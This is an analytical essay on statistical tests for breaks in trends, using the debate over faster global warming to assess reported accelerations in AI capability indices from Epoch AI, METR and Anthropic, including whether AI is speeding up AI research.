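Testing many dates for a change in trend raises the risk of a false alarm. If an analyst ran ten independent tests, each at a different date and with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true risk is lower, but it's still far above 5%.

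The remedy is to compute the statistic at every admissible date, take the largest, and compare it with the largest value that chance would produce in a series without a break. The econometrician Donald Andrews published thresholds for this maximum in 1993, and Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gave more accurate ones. For a single quantity, the statistic is the square of the estimated change divided by its standard error. These are the 5% thresholds when the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the series:

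| What may change | Date known in advance | Date found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity, such as the slope | 3.79 | 8.68 |
| Two quantities, such as level and slope | 5.97 | 11.72 |

When an analyst searches the data for the date of a change, the threshold that keeps false alarms to 10% is 10.00. Using 5.97 instead would produce false alarms much more often than that.

These values apply to long series without a trend, so researchers who study trends usually calculate their own by simulation. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) did this in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*. They generated 100,000 artificial temperature records with a constant rate of warming and searched each for the best-fitting breakpoint. To be significant, a bend in the trend had to be 2.007 times its standard error if its date was known in advance, and 3.108 times if the date was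 found by searching. Searching therefore makes the smallest significant bend about half as large again, as in Andrews's table.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. Their procedure finds the best-fitting dates for each number of breaks, then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than searching for one would by chance. This matters when a trend speeds up and later slows down, because a test for a single break can miss both changes.

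According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, tests that use the largest statistic across all candidate dates miss more real breaks than tests that average the statistic over those dates. The averaged tests don't show when the break happened, though. Most tests also assume that the break lies well inside the series, as *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* notes. With 16 models, leaving out 15% at each end excludes the two newest models from the search, and those are often the ones that prompted the question.

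### Penalties and predictions

Instead of testing for a break, an analyst can compare the models by a score that charges for complexity. The usual choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = *n* × ln(*S* ÷ *n*) + *k* × ln(*n*),

where *S* is the sum of squared errors and *k* the number of quantities estimated. The model with the lower BIC wins. With 16 points, each extra quantity costs ln(16), or 2.8. In the example above, the second line improves the first term by 16 × ln(40 ÷ 25) = 7.5. If the date was known, the jump and the bend cost 5.5 and the two-line model wins. If the analyst searched for the date, it counts as a third quantity, the cost rises to 8.3, and the single line wins. The data are the same in both cases.

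The BIC compares only the candidate models. If the true trend is steady growth with an early plateau and no candidate has that shape, the model with the best BIC will still be wrong.

A stricter check is to fit a trend to the earlier points and measure how well it predicts later ones, which an overfitted curve usually does badly. Beaulieu and colleagues fitted their model to temperatures up to 2022 and predicted 2023. In all four datasets, the actual temperature fell in the top 1% of the model's predictions, yet the full analysis found no change in the rate of warming. One very surprising point is good evidence that something unusual happened, but it can't show whether the change will last.

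Ho and colleagues extended the trend in frontier AI capabilities forward from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. But they had deliberately chosen a date just before the first reasoning models were released, so the test relied on hindsight.

Few models are available to hold out for testing a trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposed an S-shaped alternative to METR's exponential curve for time horizons, with a plateau in the near future. Because there were so few models, it judged the fit on the same ones used to draw the curve. Models released later provided a separate test, and time horizons have so far kept growing instead of levelling off.

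### How noisy a slope is

All of these methods compare slopes, and slopes measured over short periods are very noisy. Suppose that two models' scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of *σ*. The slope is the difference between the scores divided by the time between them. Variances of independent errors add, so the difference has a variance of *σ*² + *σ*² = 2*σ*², and

noise in the slope = *σ* × √2 ÷ time gap.

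If *σ* is 1.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the noise in the measured rate of improvement is about 13 points a year for models released two months apart and about 2 points a year for models released a year apart. Over two months, the noise is nearly as large as the trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models, so an apparent doubling or complete halt in that trend would not be surprising.

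More models reduce the noise, but less than one might expect. The table gives the noise in points a year for evenly spaced models and the same error of 1.5 points:

| Time from first to last model | 2 models | 5 models | 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12.7 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| 6 months | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 12 months | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 24 months | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Doubling the period halves the noise in the estimated slope. Going from two models to five over the same period cuts that noise by only a tenth, because models near the middle add little information about the slope. More frequent releases are therefore a poor substitute for waiting longer.

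### Noise that lingers

The formula assumes independent errors, but in many series an unusually high value tends to precede another. This is autocorrelation. In its simplest form,

error now = *φ* × last error + new random shock,

where *φ* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of each error carries over. A long series of *n* such points is worth only about *n* × (1 − *φ*) ÷ (1 + *φ*) independent ones. If *φ* is 0.5, that is a third of *n*, and the noise in the slope is 1.7 times as large as the formula gives. If *φ* is 0.9 from month to month, a chance deviation takes more than six months to fade by half, and until then it looks like a new level.

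Oceanographers met this problem in the North Pacific, where the pattern of surface temperatures alternates between two states that can last for decades. Some called the switches regime shifts. Rudnick and Davis (2003), in *Red noise and regime shifts*, tested a method that others had used to identify these shifts. The method, composite analysis, pools many records to look for a common change. They applied it to random series that had the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations but no regimes, and it found shifts there too. In a later reply to critics, *Comment on 'Regime shifts and red noise in the North Pacific'*, Rudnick and Davis (2006) called the rate of false positives "uncomfortably high". Their result discredits the method, but they did not conclude that real regimes were absent.

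Beaulieu and colleagues show the same effect in a breakpoint search. When they treated the errors in a temperature record as independent, they found extra changes after the 1970s, including an acceleration in 2012. These changes disappeared once the model allowed for autocorrelation.

Errors in AI scores probably carry over from one model to the next too, because successive models from one company often share training data and methods, and evaluators test several in a row with the same benchmarks and software. Plotting the best score so far for every day makes this much worse, because the chart then repeats one measurement error for weeks.

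Averaging over time can create autocorrelation where none existed. Take a random walk, a series that changes each month by a random amount unrelated to earlier changes, and average it over two-month periods. A shock in the first month of a period raises that period's average in full. A shock in the second month raises only one of the two months, so half of it appears in this period's average and the other half in the next. Successive changes in the average therefore tend to go in the same direction. If each period covers *m* months,

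correlation between successive changes = (*m*² − 1) ÷ [2 × (2*m*² + 1)],

which is 0.17 for two months, 0.21 for three and close to 0.25 for twelve. Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, established the limit of 0.25.

In quarterly averages, a single jump halfway through a quarter shows up as two quarters of above-average growth in a row. Under AI Impacts' rule of thumb, two surprising points in a row start a new trend, so an analyst could mistake the jump for the start of an acceleration. Moving averages are worse because they overlap. With a three-month moving average of a random walk, changes in neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.67.

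The economist Thayer Watkins recommends in *The Effect of Averaging Variables* using the value at a fixed point in each period, such as the last day, instead of the average. In a random walk, changes between such values are uncorrelated. For AI, this is a reason to plot a frontier score at the end of each quarter rather than its quarterly average. *Temporal aggregation of random walk processes and implications for economic analysis* (2020) gives exact formulas for both methods.

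### The dispute over faster global warming

Climate scientists have spent several years arguing over whether a well-measured trend has bent. Their dispute is useful here because much of it concerns the smallest change that the data could reveal:

smallest detectable bend = critical value × standard error of the bend.

Beaulieu and colleagues searched four temperature records ending in 2023 and found one change in the rate of warming, around 1970, but none since. In HadCRUT, a British record, the best candidate for a later break was 2012, when the rate rose 53%, from 0.19 to 0.29 °C per decade. The standard error of the difference was 0.065, so the increase was only 1.5 standard errors, well below the 3.1 needed for significance when the date is chosen by searching the data. To meet that threshold, the new rate would have had to reach 0.39 °C per decade, 107% above the old one.

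Their test could therefore easily have missed a real increase of 53%. They estimated that a change of about 35% starting around 2010 would become detectable only around 2035. A finding of no change is informative only if the report also states how large a change the test could have detected.

*Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) reduced the noise in the temperature records instead of waiting for more data. It estimated how much of each year's temperature came from El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and the Sun, and subtracted it. The unadjusted data, which now included 2024, still didn't show a change in trend with 95% confidence. In the adjusted data, a search for the date of a change found one in 2013 or 2014, with over 99% confidence in all five records. Without 2023 and 2024, only two of the five reached 95%,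 so those years added a good deal to the confidence.

The result depends on the adjustment. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but objects that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact, even though the adjustment has errors. *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming* (2026) also concludes that warming is accelerating, but says it is unclear how much such adjustments help. It reports some data snooping, which it describes as unavoidable when researchers test ideas on nearly the same data that suggested them.

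Rejecting a constant rate does not confirm the alternative the analyst tested. In Foster and Rahmstorf's two tests, a smooth quadratic curve and a two-segment line both fit the temperature data significantly better than a straight line. But the curve puts the current warming rate at 0.25 to 0.29 °C a decade, depending on the record, and the two-segment line puts it at 0.34 to 0.42 °C, so they cannot both be right.

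*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves that if a trend steepens continuously, a test for a break will eventually detect one at a specific date, even though nothing happened on that date. Vera-Valdés therefore tested for curvature directly. A quadratic curve fitted the data better than a more gently steepening one by 8 to 22 points of BIC, which is strong evidence by the usual standards. Yet the margins of error of the two curves' projections overlapped at every date up to 2050.

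Vera-Valdés also asked when an analyst who repeated the test every month could first have detected the acceleration. This meant testing 432 overlapping stretches of data, each starting in 1970, and every test was another chance of a false alarm. In NASA's record, the acceleration first appears in March 2016 without a correction for this, and in September 2023 with one. The correction delayed detection by six to seven and a half years in three of the five records. In the other two, the acceleration never became significant. When the analysis left out El Niño and the Sun, none of the 2,160 tests found an acceleration.

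Most later work supports some acceleration. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) reaches Foster and Rahmstorf's main conclusion with methods that let the rate vary more freely. However, Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, reports that the climate scientist Michael Mann still considers the rate roughly constant. Tandon also reports that Beaulieu finds the agreement among the five records reassuring but thinks the acceleration may prove temporary. Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reports that Robert Lund, who worked on the 2024 study, remains less sure that warming has sped up. Overall, there is good evidence for a faster rate but much weaker evidence for when it changed or what the new rate is.

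Removing known sources of variation could help with AI as well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that if companies published how much computation they use for training and experiments, a break in that series could explain a break in capability. Subtracting El Niño leaves the long-term trend intact because El Niño comes and goes. But computation drives the long-term trend in AI, so subtracting its effect would show only whether progress had sped up for other reasons.

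An acceleration may also show up late in a general index. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) points out that a global average can delay detection if warming speeds up at different times in different regions. An index that combines coding, mathematics and other skills can delay detection in the same way.

### Warning signs in ecology

Ecologists have tried to detect a change before it happens. A lake that is close to turning from clear to murky recovers more slowly from small disturbances, such as a storm. Its fluctuations should grow larger and each measurement should resemble the previous one more closely, so researchers look for rising variance and autocorrelation as early-warning signals.

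Seeing the second signal requires frequent measurements. Suppose disturbances to the lake shrink by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 10 days at first, and every 20 days as the lake nears its tipping point. With daily samples, the correlation between neighbouring measurements rises from 0.90 to 0.95. With monthly samples, it rises from 0.05 to 0.22. The monthly rise is larger, but a year of monthly data contains only 12 points, so the error in each estimated correlation is nearly 0.3. With a year of daily data, the error is about 0.02, so the smaller rise is much easier to detect.

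Historical cases can mislead even when the data are dense. In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching any tipping point and selected the ones that collapsed by chance. Common warning signals appeared before these collapses more often than expected. A system that happens to drift towards collapse produces a run of similar, increasingly extreme values, which looks like slowing recovery. Researchers who study only famous collapses will therefore find warning signals that have no predictive value.

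The selection problem applies to AI, since people study a benchmark's history closely because its scores jumped, and they can usually find something earlier that looks like a sign of the jump. That sign is informative only if it was absent from benchmarks whose scores did not jump.

### A simulated acceleration in AI

Ho and colleagues tested whether their method of combining benchmarks could detect a sudden acceleration in AI. They created artificial models whose capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, the real pace of the frontier, and then sped up at a chosen date. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and estimated capabilities from these scores alone. They then fitted a two-segment line to the frontier models, searching for the breakpoint, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold.

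In simulations with moderate noise, a doubling of the pace became detectable within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when progress sped up across all models than when it sped up in only a quarter of them. The simulations covered 40 to 120 new models a year, far more than the handful that set records in a real year.

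The method also produced many false alarms. When the artificial models did not accelerate, it still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Both results probably occur because a slope fitted to a few months of models is so noisy that it often passes a fixed threshold by chance, whether or not the pace has changed.

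A simple calculation shows how little such an alarm is worth alone. Suppose an analyst initially sees a one-in-four chance that progress has sped up, and the method never misses a real acceleration. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises that chance to

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.38) = 47%.

Ho and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They call their method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence.

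On real data from 2023 onwards, the method placed a breakpoint in April 2024, when the frontier's pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The slope ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2. Including earlier models gave a breakpoint in mid-2024 and a ratio of about 1.7. Reasoning models could explain the April breakpoint even though OpenAI released the first one five months later. If the fitted lines have to meet at the breakpoint, a jump in September could produce a result like this. In the steady example, a pure jump led to a breakpoint two months too early and a slope ratio of 1.9. The fit therefore can't show whether reasoning models raised the level of the trend, its slope or both.

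### Ten to twenty uneven releases

A chart of frontier models usually has 10 to 20 points, while Beaulieu and colleagues had 54 yearly temperatures since 1970. The smallest detectable bend is correspondingly large. Suppose that 16 models came out at equal intervals over two years, that each score has an error of 1.5 points, and that the old pace was 14 points a year. The last column assumes that searching for the date raises the threshold by half, as it did for temperatures:

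| Breakpoint | Noise in the bend, points a year | Smallest detectable slope ratio, known date | Smallest detectable slope ratio, searched date |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8 models | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| After 12 models, no jump allowed | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| After 12 models, jump allowed | 5.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The test would detect a true change of exactly this size only about half the time, since the measured change is as likely to fall below the detection threshold as above it. In the last row, where the final four models span about five months, the test would usually miss even a doubling of the pace, which is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Leaving out the jump term makes the test look more sensitive, but only by assuming that no jump occurred.

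The warnings about searched dates and repeated tests apply fully to AI trends. Analysts recheck their charts after every major release, so a result that would be significant in a single planned test may come from dozens of informal ones. Early-warning signals are not usable here, because 16 points are far too few to measure a change in autocorrelation. Even a constant *φ* is hard to estimate, with an error of about 0.25. Uneven spacing makes this harder, because two models released a week apart probably share more of their errors than two released six months apart.

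The published critical values don't apply here either, but an analyst can use the method behind them. This means simulating thousands of series without a break, using the real release dates and a realistic error for each model, and running the same search on each one. If the observed slope ratio is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, the bend is significant at the 5% level. For a chart of records, the simulation should include all the models and then keep only those that set a record, so that it reproduces the luck in record scores. It should also cover several values of *φ*, since the data can't determine which is right. Epoch AI and Anthropic both report slope ratios from series of about this length, and such a simulation would show how often a steady trend produces ratios as large as theirs.

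## The accelerations reported in capability indices since 2024

Epoch AI reported an acceleration in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The record score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. Two years later, Anthropic reported an acceleration in its own models, and METR spent much of the autumn of 2026 inside the company examining that acceleration.

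### The bend of April 2024

Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible breakpoints in the data on 17 record-setting models and fitted two connected lines at each one. The best two-line fit had a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for a single line. Lower is better, so two lines fit the data better even after the penalty for estimating the breakpoint date. However, only six of the 17 models came out before that breakpoint.

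Epoch AI then drew 2,000 random samples of the records, in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all. Two lines had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. When it resampled the whole dataset in the same way, 90% of the slope ratios fell between 1.3 and 3.1, and 90% of the breakpoints between March 2023 and August 2024.

These figures alone make a borderline case. They imply a bend about 3.2 times its standard error. Beaulieu and colleagues required a ratio of 3.1 when they searched 54 years of temperatures for the date of a bend, and the threshold would be a little higher with 17 data points.

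A fit whose lines have to meet also can't show a jump. Fitting other shapes to the same 17 records helps with this limitation, as does Claude Fable 5, a model that came out after the analysis ended. It is dated 9 June 2026 and scored 162.5.

| Shape fitted to the 17 records | Points a year before | Points a year after | Jump | Squared error | Prediction for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
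| Single line | 10.9 | 10.9 | – | 237 | 156.9 |
| Jump in September 2024, same slope | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 161 | 156.0 |
| Bend in April 2024, no jump | 8.3 | 15.5 | – | 138 | 162.9 |
| Jump and bend in September 2024 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 133 | 161.1 |

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. The two trend shapes with a bend come within 1.5 points of Fable 5's score, while the two without one miss it by about 6 points, more than three times the likely error in the score. Fable 5's score comes from a later version of the index, and record scores tend to be slightly too high, but neither is likely to account for a 6-point gap. The faster pace therefore lasted, though the data can't show how much of the change was a jump.

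The size of the bend depends heavily on where the series begins. Without the three oldest records, from December 2021 and January 2022, the slope before September 2024 falls from 8.3 to 4.5 points a year, and the slope ratio in the last row rises from 1.6 to 3.0. Those three scores are very uncertain. The error range for the oldest model, DeepMind's Gopher, is 82 to 110.

GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model without reasoning training, provides a rough check on the two trend lines. It scored 137.2 in February 2025, close to the 136.7 predicted by the line through all the earlier records and well above the 132.8 predicted by the line without the three oldest. This result supports the smaller bend, though one model isn't conclusive.

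### Faster growth in time horizons

Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. This estimate again depends on where the early period starts. In the data Epoch used, the horizon was about 2 seconds for GPT-2 in November 2019, 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It doubled about every 6.3 months from GPT-2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about every 4.3 months from there to Opus 4.5, a slope ratio of 1.4. If the early period starts with GPT-4 instead, its doubling time is 8.4 months and the ratio is almost 2.

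The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, popst similarly argues that the acceleration may be temporary because companies were scaling up expensive methods from a very low base.

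No slowdown has appeared so far. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, the same doubling time reported from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

popst makes a further point about causes. The ECI bent at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. AI that speeds up AI research is therefore a poor explanation for the 2024 bend, whatever it may explain later.

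### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the acceleration again, this time by how well different curves predicted models they had not yet seen. It used four measures:

| Measure | Contents | First forecast used data up to | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, with records back to March 2022 | June 2024 | Yes |
| Time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | METR's tasks, version 1.1 | January 2024 | Yes |
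| Mathematics index | Questions from several mathematics tests | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, another allowed at most one breakpoint, and another gave reasoning and non-reasoning models separate lines. The other five steepened smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic speed-up, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

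Epoch AI tested the curves by using them as a forecaster would. It fitted each curve to the earliest few AI models, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process to the end of the series. It ranked the curves by their typical error over the following six months, a period it had chosen in advance. It then repeated the ranking with small parts of the data left out, and counted any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best.

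Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several smoothly steepening curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice between them affects forecasts, because two straight lines imply a steady pace from now on, while a steepening curve implies that progress will keep speeding up.

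The best-performing curve also depends partly on hindsight. Nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models in June 2024, because none had been released, so the curve could help forecasters only after the change had begun. Epoch AI adds that "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer.

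A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

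### Whether the indices share an error

The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence of an acceleration than it would be if they were independent. They cover many of the same models on the same release dates, and mathematics tests count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. All three also use an S-shaped curve to turn successes and failures into a scale. If that curve exaggerates gains near the top of a benchmark, it could make all three appear to accelerate.

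Epoch AI built its WeirdML index with nearly the same method as its mathematics index and found a linear trend, so the method does not produce an acceleration in every series. The choice of tasks could still bias the results, because the other three measures all favour work that companies train for.

The bias could also run the other way. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, suggests that capability indices may produce straight lines because people write benchmarks in response to models and companies train models in response to benchmarks. In that case, the indices would understate a real acceleration. Nobody has yet measured how strong either bias is. The best test would be a measure that is built differently and goes back well before 2024, but few exist.

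### Claude Mythos Preview and the ratio of 4.3

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3 on the company's own version of the index, the AECI, across three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

The highest ratio, 4.3, comes from placing the breakpoint latest, at Claude Opus 4.6. That model came out only two months before Mythos Preview, and the slope after it depends on a single new model. Two months at 4.3 times the old pace equal 8.6 months of progress at the old pace, as in the title of the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Mythos Preview was therefore about 6.6 months ahead of the old trend line.

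Suppose that this was a pure jump and that every earlier model lay exactly on the old line. Then, approximately,

slope ratio = (months since the breakpoint + 6.6) ÷ months since the breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Months before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio from a pure jump |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8 | 1.8 |

This almost exactly matches the range Anthropic reported. A single high score above a trend that has not accelerated is therefore enough to explain the whole range, including the lower figure.

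The score itself was also uncertain. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year, so an error of 1.5 points in each of the last two scores would raise or lower the ratio of 4.3 by about 0.8.

The ratio stayed fairly stable when Anthropic left out parts of the data, but the system card gives no figures for the refits as of past release dates. These checks are sensible ways to find errors in the data, but they cannot establish a trend from one new model. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the change of slope would continue with later models.

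Claude Opus 4.7 then scored well below Mythos Preview, back towards the earlier trend line. Anthropic's method leaves out such a model because it counts only models that set a new record. This rule is reasonable for tracking the frontier, but it removes results that would suggest a jump was temporary.

Opus 4.7 is also an imperfect test. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus ones. If Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computation for Mythos Preview, the jump could be real and progress could still return to a slower rate afterwards.

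### Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI

The cause of a bend matters under Anthropic's safety policy, but it can't be determined from the bend alone. The company concluded in April that this bend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI. It had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that they had worked without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic considered the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details were confidential.

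The timing supported the same conclusion. Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier, weaker models, and the effect of Mythos Preview on research would show up only in its successors. Several early reports that it had made a major research contribution by itself also turned out, on inspection, to have overstated its role. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

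The remaining argument used a staff survey, in which technical employees estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this speeds up overall progress much less than fourfold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times as large.

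Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the survey figure, calling it very unlikely that AI was worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast. If the true uplift was smaller, Anthropic's conclusion about April is safer, but the survey is a poor way to detect change. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research.

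### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives several figures for the speed-up, which mean different things. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets them out:

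| Slope ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | Growth of the AECI since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% interval around that estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Range of estimates under other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | Estimate with models from all developers |
| About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | METR's overall judgement |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same range and the same figure for all developers. Some other accounts use different baselines. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the last twelve months with the twelve before. METR's baseline covers 19 months.

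That baseline begins just before Epoch AI's breakpoint, so METR measured an acceleration on top of the one in 2024. If the ratio for all developers applied to the public frontier, the pace would now be about 2.6 times that of 2022 and 2023 (1.85 × 1.4).

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes 1, which would mean no change, but it applies to only one way of analysing the data. Across different methods, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and at the lower end there is almost no acceleration.

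METR offers two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, competitors' models, which held most of the records in the earlier period, would have inflated the combined trend in that period and made the later acceleration look too small.

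Public ECI scores suggest part of the gap comes from Anthropic catching up. Claude 3 Opus held the record in February 2024. By November 2025, Anthropic's best model, Opus 4.5, was 4 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and in June 2026 Fable 5 took the record back.

| Period | Anthropic's best model, points a year | Best model from any developer, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to November 2025 | 13 | 16 |
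| November 2025 to June 2026 | 23 | 15 |

Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of about 1.7, while the frontier as a whole kept the pace it had held since 2024. The rates for the second period could each be wrong by about 5 points a year, and they combine two versions of the index. The data end in June, so they don't contradict METR's figure of 1.4, which includes newer models. They still show that one company's pace can change much more than that of the frontier it is overtaking.

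### What the unreleased models changed

METR could also include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone were still consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the old slope before and after it. In his view, the newer internal models rule this out because they kept moving away from the old trend line. Including them also raised the estimated slope ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

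The new points make a pure jump unlikely, but a jump followed by a smaller increase in slope still fits the data. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with other trend lines. With a jump at Mythos Preview and the smaller Sonnet models left out, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. When the new slope began ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos Preview to affect research, the ratio was 1.69. These are one commenter's rough refits of a published chart, but they show that part of the 1.9 ratio may come from fitting a change in slope without allowing for a jump, which spreads the Mythos jump over a year.

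Unreleased models are also easy to misdate. If an analyst dates them by when they were ready but dates older models by their public release, the trend line steepens at the end, just as it does when delays before release shrink. Avoiding this error requires using the same kind of date for every model on the chart.

Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, according to dprkay. At the current pace of 29 points a year, that lead equals about three weeks of progress. The scores come from Anthropic because METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, as Lorica points out.

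### Causes, thresholds and redactions

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the rise to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

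Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of capability progress. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If this matters as much as their labour, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of their speed, and they would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra thinks the figure is about 10 times by now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

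In April Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift of roughly 40 times. Under its assumption, a fourfold uplift would raise the pace by only about 30%, compared with 55% to 100% under Cotra's. According to Cotra, employees now informally report an uplift of about 12 times from internal models. Whether that is enough to explain a doubling depends mostly on which assumption is right, and we can't tell from public data.

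The answer matters for the doubling threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra describes the baseline as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and believes the company has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had less confidence in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2 and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The interval around the AECI estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish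 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Readers can therefore examine the published AECI chart, but they have to take the 80% on trust. METR also quotes an Anthropic researcher who preferred an explanation other than AI, but the published text replaces that explanation with "redacted non-AI factor", as dprkay noticed. METR says that much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

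### How the three cases compare

| | ECI bend of 2024 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models after the breakpoint | 11 of 17 | 1 to 3, depending on the breakpoint | Public models since October 2025, plus at least four unreleased entries |
| Choice of breakpoint | Found by searching, with a 90% interval of 17 months | Three dates tried, with ratios from 1.86 to 4.3 | October 2025, chosen when the bend was already known |
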